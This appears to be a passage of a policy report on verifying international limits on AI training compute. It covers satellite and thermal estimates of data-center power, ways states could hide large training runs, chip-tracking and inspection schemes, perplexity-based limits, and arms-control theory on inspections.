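The Omaha result was unusually good. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, partly because an image can't show how fast the fans are turning. Where Epoch AI had other figures for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures. But it had used some of the same figures to adjust the model, so this is an easier test than new sites would be. Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

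Suppose an agreement limited each site to 300 megawatts for computing. If errors are equally likely in both directions, about 10% of estimates are too low by more than a factor of 1.4, and another 10% are too high by more than that. Monitors would therefore need an estimate below about 214 megawatts to be 90% confident that a site was under the limit, and above 420 megawatts to be 90% confident that it was over. An estimate between those values would justify asking questions but would only weakly support an accusation.

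Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. Analysts had mistaken the air-cooled condensers outside for cooling towers.

The method also fails if the cooling equipment isn't visible. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, but it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter. For now, a company can build a large AI site that the cooling model can't measure, even without trying to evade monitors.

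Other sources can narrow the range. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building for the data center that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas. The estimates came from different kinds of evidence, including direct reports of power capacity and the cooling model, and ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts. Epoch AI settled on 147 megawatts.

#### How much of the world the database covers

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because Epoch AI also has to estimate the world total, from chip sales data. The database's share had been about 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

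The Epoch AI database lists 99 sites, which can supply 15.7 gigawatts to their computing equipment. Most are in the United States, where local governments often publish building and air quality permits. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three sites were Chinese when the database had 86, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. The low count is therefore not evidence that China has few AI data centers. An agreement between the United States and China would need good coverage of both countries, which governments' own satellites and records might provide.

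### From power to chips and training runs

Dividing a site's power by the power each chip needs gives an estimate of the number of chips. The power per chip has to include electricity for the rest of the server and the network, so for most chips that Nvidia doesn't make, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's own power rating by 1.74. If the Omaha building held chips rated at 1 kilowatt, its 191 megawatts could run about 110,000 of them.

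An image doesn't show which chips are inside a data center, so Epoch AI usually infers the type from who owns the site and when it started operating. It assumes chips go into use about three months after they are sold. For example, it assumes a Microsoft data center that started operating by the second quarter of 2025 used Nvidia's B200. This method depends on knowing who owns the site and what the owner has been buying.

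#### The estimate for Colossus

xAI's first Colossus data center, in Memphis, has a published capacity of 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip for the whole site. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations from the cooling equipment gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that allows anywhere from 130,000 to 330,000 chips.

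An outsider without the published figures would also have to guess the type of chip, which matters because newer chips do more arithmetic with the same electricity. If the site were as efficient as Colossus 2, which uses about 0.86 kilowatts of electricity for computing per H100-equivalent, the same image would be consistent with roughly 170,000 to 420,000 H100-equivalents, assuming a facility overhead of 1.4.

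The substations gave a closer estimate. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for one of them, and a later image showed another of about the same size. Together with 8 megawatts from an older substation, that suggests a total of 308 megawatts, close to the 300 that the utility said xAI would receive. The study made this comparison after the utility had announced its figure, so it wasn't a blind test. Estimates based on substations also miss power generated on site, and Colossus had its own gas turbines.

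#### What those chips could train

If 200,000 chips each have a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieve 40% of it for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform

200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

This is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The table applies the same assumptions to the whole range of power estimates and compares the results with the lowest and highest training ceilings in the proposals described earlier.

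| | Low estimate | Published figure | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total power | 200 megawatts | 300 megawatts | 500 megawatts |
| Chips | 130,000 | 200,000 | 330,000 |
| FLOP in 90 days | 4 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^27 |
| Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | 5 hours | 3.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | 217 days | 145 days | 87 days |

Better images of Colossus would be almost useless for enforcing a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The site could pass that ceiling in an afternoon at any of these estimates, so monitors would need to know what the chips were doing. The error in the estimates matters more under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, because a 90-day run would exceed it at the high estimate and stay well below it at the other two.

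The precision of the arithmetic adds a further factor of two, because many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers. If the top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second is for 16-bit numbers, the same chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days using 8-bit numbers. An agreement would have to specify how to count operations at each precision, and an image of the building could not show which precision the chips were using.

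A limit on the speed of a cluster is easier to check with satellite images. Even the low estimate for Colossus exceeds the proposed limit of 10^20 operations per second, which is equivalent to 100,000 chips at 10^15 each. This still assumes that the building is full of AI chips of about that speed and that they work as one cluster, but it does not depend on how xAI uses them.

The same chips could spend those 90 days answering users' questions instead of training a model. They would need the same building and cooling equipment, so an ordinary satellite image would look the same. They could also be idle for part of the time. Epoch AI reports that data centers typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average. An image also doesn't show whose work the chips are doing, because AI companies rent computing capacity from one another, often under secret deals.

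### Thirty-five turbines and fifteen permits

xAI used gas turbines at Colossus to generate some of its own electricity. By the Federation of American Scientists' account, the company had been offered permits in 2024 for 15 temporary turbines. On March 31, 2025, a photographer flew over the site for an environmental group, and the pictures showed 35. The study calls this a clear violation of the permits.

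Residents complained, and xAI began dismantling the extra turbines. By July 2025 it had approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 19 shows 12 turbines, within the new limit.

This was much faster than the nearly seven years between the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar and the start of its dismantling. The turbines stood in the open, so anyone could count them in a photograph and compare the total with the number the permits allowed. The people who breathed the exhaust had a strong reason to complain. No foreign government was involved, and xAI needed permission from local authorities to keep running any turbines.

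The original evidence came from an airplane, which another country could not have flown over Memphis without permission. The study argues that a satellite image would have worked too. That is plausible, because analysts later counted the remaining turbines in a satellite image.

For its second Memphis site, Colossus 2, xAI put gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI's researchers suggested that xAI may have done this to get faster approval, according to TechSpot. An agreement would need to cover a data center's power supply wherever it is located, because counting only the equipment inside the site's fence could miss power plants like these.

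### The case against relying on images

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing behind AI, argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought it was difficult to tell the number, type or power use of chips from an image. The federation agrees in its study that ordinary satellite images cannot show chips or other indoor equipment, but says they are still useful for independently checking construction and visible equipment, and for making broad estimates of capacity.

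Epoch AI's work has weakened the objection about power. At a large site with visible cooling, analysts can usually estimate capacity to within a factor of 1.4. But Heim and Pilz were right to separate capacity from use, because even a perfect estimate of capacity wouldn't show how much electricity a site was drawing on a given day.

The objection about chips remains strong. Epoch AI can estimate the number of chips at many sites because it combines images with company statements and purchase records. A government running a secret site would publish neither. Analysts could then estimate only a range for the site's power from the images, and would have to guess the rest.

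AI data centers are also hard to tell from those that store files or run websites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centers' electricity went to work other than AI, though the AI share has probably grown since. AI chips need more cooling for their size than most other computing equipment, which may leave a visible difference, but Scher and Thiergart expect a government could hide it fairly easily.

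These objections matter less if a party has declared a site. Suppose a government declares an AI data center with 100,000 chips and 150 megawatts of total power. If an image shows enough cooling for 500 megawatts, monitors have good reason to ask for an explanation, even though they can't count the chips. If the image shows cooling for about 150 megawatts, the declaration is plausible but unproven, because the same power could run a different number of chips, depending on their efficiency.

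### What thermal images add

Cooling units can sit on a roof for months before anyone turns them on. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a blog post by SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, describes a 50-megawatt data hall in Vineland, New Jersey, with a reported start date of October 2025. Its cooling units were in place, but a drone with a thermal camera found the roof uniformly cold, and SynMax concluded that the hall was not yet operating. An analyst counting the units in an ordinary photograph might have concluded that it was ready to run.

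Drones can fly close to a building, but a foreign government would need permission to use one. SatVu says its thermal image of the bitcoin-mining center in Texas, taken from orbit, similarly shows which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. The company advertised this as "near-real-time" monitoring, but Payload, a space news outlet, reported that the image came from SatVu's first thermal satellite, whose camera had already failed. The image therefore shows what such a sensor can detect, but it is little evidence of how quickly SatVu could deliver a new picture.

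SatVu did not name the site. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that the same town is home to a 700-megawatt bitcoin mine. A heat source that large is easy to detect. But a bitcoin mine is hard to tell apart from an AI data center by heat alone, because mining computers and AI chips both turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Training a model would be just as hard to tell apart from serving one to users.

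A thermal image shows surface temperature, which is difficult to convert into megawatts because a chiller's temperature also depends on the weather and on how hard its fans are working. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal images of operating data centers as a subject for future research. SatVu's newer satellite should make this research easier.

Thermal images would be most useful for checking a promise to shut a site down, because monitors would only need to know whether the site was hot or cold. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitors could confirm a shutdown from a site's power draw and its on-site generators, and potentially from thermal images. Nobody has tested this under an agreement. An operator who knew when the satellite was coming could try to fake a shutdown by pausing the chips before each pass. A two-hour pause once a day would reduce computing time by only about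 8%, although the equipment might not cool down that quickly. A meter on the power line would make this deception much harder.

### Finding a site that nobody has reported

Epoch AI usually learns about a data center from a company announcement, a news report or an existing database, and then searches for its exact location in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked over images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They identified the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon data center in Indiana.

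Images do sometimes lead analysts to new sites. While searching for part of a Meta data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI's researchers found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. But they were already looking where they expected to find a data center. A search of a whole country would cover far more factories and warehouses, and analysts might not have an earlier example of the owner's designs to compare with.

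The early stages of construction are especially hard to interpret. In May 2024, five months before Khazna's announcement, the Ajman site had some storage units and two fenced construction yards. Many other projects start the same way, so the site is easier to recognize as a data center in hindsight. A builder can also skip the most visible stages by using an existing building, as xAI did when it put Colossus in a former appliance factory.

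Large data centers are easier to spot in satellite images. The Abilene data center will cover an area larger than 450 soccer fields, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that the massive chillers at such sites are hard to hide. This is probably true of sites built like Abilene, though Amazon's standard buildings are an exception.

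Smaller sites may still stand out if their cooling equipment looks too large for the building. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that a 10-megawatt site, with about 10,000 H100s, could fit in a building of 2,000 square meters. It would probably have large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A large array of cooling equipment beside a small building would therefore be unusual. However, 3% of a million small buildings is 30,000, so analysts would also have to consider the size and type of the equipment.

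Software could do the first search of satellite images for data centers. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, on known data centers. It recognized every one in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* cautions that this is a single analysis and that better methods might find smaller sites. The success of a search across a country would also depend on how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers. The Federation of American Scientists describes automated detection as still mainly conceptual.

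Someone hiding a data center could also use an industrial plant as cover. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty, notes that aluminum smelters need about as much power as large data centers, and that satellite images reveal the transmission lines that supply them. Monitors could follow the lines to a plant but couldn't tell from them what was inside, so the draft suggests that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that nobody had converted it into a data center. According to the draft, it is also unlikely that any large data center now gets its power through buried lines, as Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya did.

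## Undeclared computing and the content of training runs, 2023 to 2026

Even if monitors could recognize every large data center from orbit, they might miss AI chips running at sites that are too small or too well hidden, and images would not show what the chips at known sites were computing. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers published four schemes for dealing with these problems. All four rely mainly on tracking chips and checking how people use them, and give satellites a smaller role. No government has adopted any of them.

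### Four schemes for checking an agreement

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that AI chips record their own use. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into a chip would save a short fingerprint of the part of the AI model in the chip's memory. The developer would have to keep the data and settings from every training run. Inspectors could then pick a chip, ask the developer which run had produced its fingerprint, and check the answer by repeating short stretches of that run on computers that both sides trusted.

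Inspectors would only need to check a random sample of chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s, and an agreement limits training runs to 10^25 FLOP. The company passes the limit and performs another 10^25 FLOP over the next 30 days. Even at full speed, this takes about 3,900 chips, or 3.9% of the company's H100s. About 95% of those chips would save a fingerprint during the month, so a randomly chosen chip has a 3.7% chance of exposing the violation. Inspecting 62 randomly chosen chips would therefore give a 90% chance of catching it.

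Inspectors have an advantage over a satellite in a known orbit because the company can't predict which chips they will choose. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors would be enough to catch a run of this size anywhere in the world, assuming 10 million chips worldwide. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

Inspectors can't select a chip for inspection if they don't know it exists. Shavit therefore proposes that governments record every advanced chip at the factory and track it to its owner. Searching for data centers would be only "a second layer of assurance."

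In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten methods. A country could use five of them without the other side's permission: satellites and other remote sensors, whistleblowers, data on power use, customs records and financial records. The other five were inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, and chips that report their location or use. They listed satellites as a way to find unauthorized data centers and chip factories, but not unauthorized training.

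Wasil and colleagues considered infrared images especially promising because the heat from computing is hard to mask. But their list of evasion techniques includes building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water. They would use spies, power records and chips that report their location to find such sites.

Scher and Thiergart were more skeptical of satellites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they recommended tracking chips instead of data centers, partly because fewer than 20 factories make the chips and a government could probably hide a site with 5,000 of them. They would still monitor data center construction, but expected this to be less reliable.

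Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ranked satellites lowest. Their scheme has six layers, each of which might eventually be enough to verify an agreement on its own:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that tap the network between chips
- sensors that measure things like a chip's power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
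- national intelligence agencies

Satellite imagery is one of 15 "supplementary" methods that a violator could clearly get around or that cover too little. However, Baker and colleagues point out that getting around them can create other risks of exposure. A government that builds underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and any of the people involved might talk.

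This ranking is low partly because Baker and colleagues had in mind a state determined to conceal a violation. Satellites would be more useful against a company that was careless or in a hurry, as in the case of xAI's extra turbines in Memphis.

### What a 50-megawatt site could train

Fifty megawatts is about the smallest site that analysts can identify well from images. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the power needed for 100,000 H100s at about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a 50-megawatt site holds about 33,000 chips. If they achieve 40% of a top speed of 10^15 operations per second for a year, they perform

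33,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10^26 FLOP

This is nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The chip count is lower than the first section's 59,000 H100-equivalents for 50 megawatts because that figure assumed newer chips and left out the power for cooling.

The table updates the example for newer chips. The second row uses the efficiency of Colossus 2 and adds 40% for cooling and other overhead. The third adds two more years of progress at the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, a 1.6-fold improvement in performance per watt each year.

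| Chips at a 50-megawatt site | H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100s | 33,000 | 4 × 10^26 | 21 hours | 9 days | 2.4 years |
| As efficient as at Colossus 2 | 42,000 | 5 × 10^26 | 17 hours | 7 days | 1.9 years |
| After two more years of progress | 110,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 6.5 hours | 3 days | 9 months |

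Training with 8-bit numbers could halve these times. The three columns of times cover the ceilings in current proposals. A single undeclared site of this size could exceed the two lower ceilings within days, so monitors would need to find it before it started running. They would have much longer under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP.

The table also shows why an agreement that sets a limit in megawatts would have to keep revising it. If chips keep improving at this rate, a 50-megawatt site, which today is too small to reach 10^27 FLOP in a year, could do it in nine months by late 2028.

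### Sites too small to recognize

A violator that can wait a year needs far less than 50 megawatts. The next table shows how many H100s could reach each ceiling in that time, again running at 40% of top speed. The equipment descriptions draw on *How to Catch a GPU*.

| Ceiling on a training run | H100s needed | Site power | What stands outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 120 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units |
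| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 1.2 megawatts | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | 120 megawatts | Cooling equipment for a hyperscale site |

The 80 chips in the first row would fit in a 12-meter container and cost about $2.5 million at 2025 prices. About 43% of American commercial buildings have the same kind of air conditioning as the container would. Better satellites would not help, because the container's cooling equipment would look the same as the equipment beside millions of other buildings.

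The two proposals that ban training above 10^27 FLOP, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and the other by Anthony Aguirre, also require a license for training above 10^25 FLOP. Satellites could help enforce the ban but would be little help in finding unlicensed runs.

#### Spreading a run across many sites

A violator could also divide a large run among small sites. Google trained early Gemini models across several data centers, though it owned fast links between them and did not need to conceal the training. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, or 100,000 chips in total. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use. They expect a determined government would accept some loss of efficiency, such as a 30% higher cost.

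Dispersal has a drawback for the violator because it gives monitors more sites to find. If monitors had an independent 10% chance of finding each of the 20 sites, their chance of finding at least one would be 88%. The chance would be much lower if all 20 used the same disguise and it worked. Finding one site with 5,000 chips wouldn't prove that a larger run was under way. But if the agreement required governments to declare sites of that size, finding an undeclared one would establish a violation and give inspectors a reason to look for the rest.

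### Hiding a large site

#### Underwater

The study by Teague and colleagues is the most detailed assessment of one way to hide a large site, although it relies on calculations, not a test. Microsoft ran a data center with 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates a commercial one off Hainan. Nobody has built a seabed data center nearly large enough for 100,000 H100s.

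Satellites would have trouble finding such a site once it was running. Radar and ordinary cameras can't detect equipment 35 meters down. Its 150 to 200 megawatts of heat would spread through moving coastal water and usually warm the surface by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. In a calm lake, the same heat could raise the temperature by about 0.7°C or more, which satellites might detect. SatVu's newer satellite takes much sharper images than the older instruments that measure sea temperature, but it lacks the infrared bands needed for that measurement.

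Repairs are the main obstacle for the violator. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Many of these failures require someone to unplug a part or clean a cable. A government could install many spares, but this would add cost and delay.

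Construction is also much easier to detect than operation. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay large enough power cables. Satellites can follow these ships, including ones that have turned off their tracking signals, and can monitor the shipyards able to build large pressure vessels. This method would not work if the builders finished before monitoring began, or if the work looked like an ordinary wind farm connection.

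#### Underground or inside another building

Teague and colleagues conclude that a violator would more likely use an underground site or a disguised building. Technicians could easily reach the chips in either. A disguised building is easier to set up, since the equipment could arrive in ordinary shipments and the staff would look like any other workforce.

Analysts could still use satellites to look for heat escaping from an underground site and the rock dug out to build it. But a working mine also has ventilation shafts and piles of rock, so analysts could fail to recognize a well-disguised data center, as they did with Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that monitors could not fully rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

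#### In orbit

Companies and governments are also planning data centers in space. *China's lead in orbital data centres risks leaving Europe behind* (Euronews, 2026) puts China ahead of Europe. *Millions of satellites orbiting Earth?* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that astronomers hope the International Court of Justice can help slow the growth in the number of satellites.

A data center in orbit would be hard to hide because other countries can detect the launch and track the satellite. Its solar panels also limit its power. Sunlight near Earth carries about 1.4 kilowatts per square meter, so panels that turn 30% of it into electricity would need to cover around 120,000 square meters, or about 17 soccer fields, to supply 50 megawatts. Analysts could therefore estimate the power of an orbital site more directly than that of a building, although a large fleet of small satellites would raise the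 same questions as a run spread across many sites on the ground.

Finding out what the satellites were computing would be harder, because inspectors couldn't visit them. Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty requires governments to share information about their activities in space, but only as far as they find it feasible and practicable. *Building trust in space through greater transparency* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes a UN consultation in Vienna on how to make this article work better. None of the four verification schemes covers orbital data centers in detail.

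### Following the chips, the power and the people

Hidden sites still need chips, which few companies can make. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. The parties to an agreement could therefore count new chips at a few factories. In the worst case, governments could stop production.

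Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, with no owner identified. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

If those million chips matched H100s in performance, they could perform more than 10^28 FLOP in a year, over ten times the highest proposed ceiling. This is an extreme upper limit, because the chips are probably scattered among many owners. But sales records alone can't rule out a large secret run. If governments tracked all new chips, the search for missing ones would get easier with time, because no more could go missing and the old ones would wear out or become outdated.

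Power use gives another clue, because data centers draw electricity steadily while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Bitcoin mines, refrigerated warehouses and some factories also draw power steadily, and US officials have identified 137 bitcoin and other cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Monitors would need the utility's records, which the suspected government might control. A government could also generate its own power, which would not appear in those records. The US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens of megawatts or more.

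A secret project also needs people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, and these counts leave out most of the builders, electricians and suppliers. Any of these people could report a violation if they had a safe way to do so and a reason to. Wasil and colleagues cite an American program that paid $83 million to three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the investment firm Merrill Lynch. But that program worked in a country whose government wanted the information. A government hiding its own violation could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and the team could shrink further as AI takes over more of the research.

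These traces are most useful when combined. An expert on satellite images interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) suggested tracking hyperscale construction through both commercial images and announcements of chip purchases. A secret site would have no announcements, but analysts could still use missing chips and an unexplained power line to decide which buildings to examine. The IAEA has usually found undeclared nuclear sites in a similar way.

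*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty with the strictest limits, would use nearly all of these sources. Police and intelligence agencies would locate existing chips, and the treaty would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Satellites could contribute very little to finding groups that small, so enforcement would depend on chip records, informants and surprise inspections.

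### What a declared site is computing

At a declared site, monitors know where the chips are but can't tell from images whether the chips are training a model or running one for users. Inspectors therefore need a way to find out what each chip has been used for without learning the developer's secrets.

#### Counting the chips

The simplest step is an inventory. Inspectors visit the site, compare serial numbers with the owner's declaration and install cameras to check that nobody removes anything. Scher and Thiergart say governments could start immediately if they allowed access.

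Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away. The chip has to use a secret digital key to reply, so that another device can't answer in its place. Someone who extracted the key could fake the location, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against this.

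#### Accounting for their time

An inventory shows how much computing a site could do. To find out how much went into training, inspectors could ask the operator to account for every chip's time. For a site with 10,000 chips, the operator would have to account for 7.2 million chip-hours every 30 days. The operator would list the jobs that used those hours, and inspectors would repeat a few on trusted computers to see whether the results match.

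Unexplained computing could hide a violation. If the operator can't explain 5% of the month's chip-hours, 360,000 are unaccounted for. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, they would provide about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the lowest proposed ceiling, so the operator could reach that ceiling in two months.

Prohibited training runs are much harder to detect at large sites. A site with 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would use only 0.08% of its computing. To rule one out, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of the total. If the ceiling were 10^27 FLOP, a violation would use almost 80% of the total, and fairly rough records would be enough to reveal it.

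*How to Catch a GPU* is more optimistic, arguing that low ceilings don't weaken the monitoring of declared sites, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. That would be true if inspectors could reliably identify everything a chip did. The argument is less convincing for methods that estimate totals from power use or check only a sample of jobs.

Checking even one training job has unsolved problems. Shavit's scheme needs a test to distinguish genuine training records from fakes, and later researchers found ways to fool the method it builds on. Repeating a job never gives exactly the same result because of small hardware errors, so inspectors have to tolerate some difference. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, which would need separate rules.

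#### Building the check into the hardware

Inspectors could instead limit what the chips can do. Chips working together on a training run usually have to exchange huge amounts of data. For example, a model's trillion weights (the values that training adjusts) might take up 2 terabytes, while a million words of text take up about 6 megabytes. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Each group could still answer users' questions, but it could not efficiently join a larger run. Some newer training methods exchange data less often, so the links would have to be slow enough to stop those too.

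Another proposal is a guard processor attached to each AI chip. It could save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. A protective case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In a November 2024 paper, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips.

The table shows researchers' estimates of readiness, as given in each source. Nobody has tested any of the methods against a government trying to cheat on an AI agreement.

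| Method | What it could show | Claimed readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspections and cameras | Declared chips are still on site | Ready now, if governments allow access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation that staff know about | Little preparation needed, but effectiveness unclear (Baker and colleagues) |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Chips can't join a large run | Minor changes to existing technology (Scher and Thiergart) |
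| Guard processors | What each chip is doing | One version in less than two years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether declared jobs explain the site's activity | Unsolved technical problems (Baker and colleagues) |
| Security features inside chips | A trustworthy record of use | Some versions are common, but a state could probably defeat them (Baker and colleagues) |

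The technical methods have received little funding for the size of the problem. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for guard processors and related designs in 2024, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware methods. In July 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* still described the solutions as unfinished.

If none of these methods were ready, governments could fall back on more intrusive ones. Inspectors could stay at a site permanently and read the developer's code, or the operator could turn the chips off. A shutdown is the easiest to verify, but it also stops all permitted work. Governments that signed an agreement soon would therefore have to accept more intrusion or more lost computing than if they signed after the hardware was ready.

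### How the choice of limit changes what satellites can do

Satellites are most useful for verifying limits on data center size, such as proposed bans on clusters faster than 10^19 or 10^20 operations per second, though a site at the 10^19 limit is close to the smallest they can reliably find.

For a limit on total FLOP, satellite images can only put an upper bound on the computing a known site could have done. That is sometimes enough to show that the site stayed under the limit. If a data center uses H100s and images show that it can draw no more than 50 megawatts, it can't have reached 10^27 FLOP in a year. But the images can't show that it stayed below 10^24 FLOP, which it could reach in less than a day.

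In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Satellites can't measure perplexity. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki wanted to use it as a shared standard. AI companies would agree not to pass a certain level until their methods for monitoring AI behavior had improved enough.

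Lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, compared with 2.1 for a model scoring 0.76.

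Perplexity is closer than FLOP to what an agreement is meant to control, because developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training efficiency improves about threefold a year. A fixed ceiling on FLOP therefore allows more capable models every year, while a fixed limit on perplexity does not, at least for the first stage of training.

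But someone has to run the test on the actual model. OpenAI tests its models on private computer code that it keeps out of their training data, and other companies use their own. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 that this makes the companies' scores impossible to compare, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A common test would have to stay secret, because otherwise a developer could train a model on the answers. A developer trying to stay within a limit would also have a reason to submit a model weaker than its best.

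Kaplan also objected that perplexity doesn't capture the effects of later training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same score, about 0.904, but they rate 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference came from later training, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Kaplan warned that limiting only the first stage of training would push companies to do more of the later training, which might be more dangerous.

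OpenAI's proposal did not name anyone outside the companies to check the scores. Kaplan suggested putting independent evaluators inside the companies, where they could test the models themselves.

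## Secrecy, response time and punishment in proposed AI agreements, 2025 and 2026

Evaluators who work inside an AI company can learn how it trains its models, and a government may not want a rival's inspectors to learn this. Governments might therefore refuse checks they would otherwise want. Even with good access, inspectors may find a violation too late to stop it, or the other side may have no effective way to punish it. In November 2025, researchers published a draft agreement meant to address all three problems. By December 2026, governments had proposed nothing that would let them check each other's AI development.

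### Why inspections can defeat an agreement

The world spent about 2.2% of its output on the military in 2016. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals so seldom agree to spend less, since both could save money without changing the balance between them. Fear of cheating is only part of the answer, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. But inspectors see other things too, so a visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles may also reveal how to attack it.

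So monitors must learn enough to make cheating a bad bet, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Leaving out the discount on future benefits, Coe and Vaynman's condition for the first requirement is

value of the deal × [s + (1 − s) × d] ≥ s × gain − cost

Here s is the chance that a secret weapons program succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that monitors detect it if it hasn't yet succeeded. In the model, a new weapon immediately becomes public, so the cheater loses the deal whether the program succeeds or is detected.

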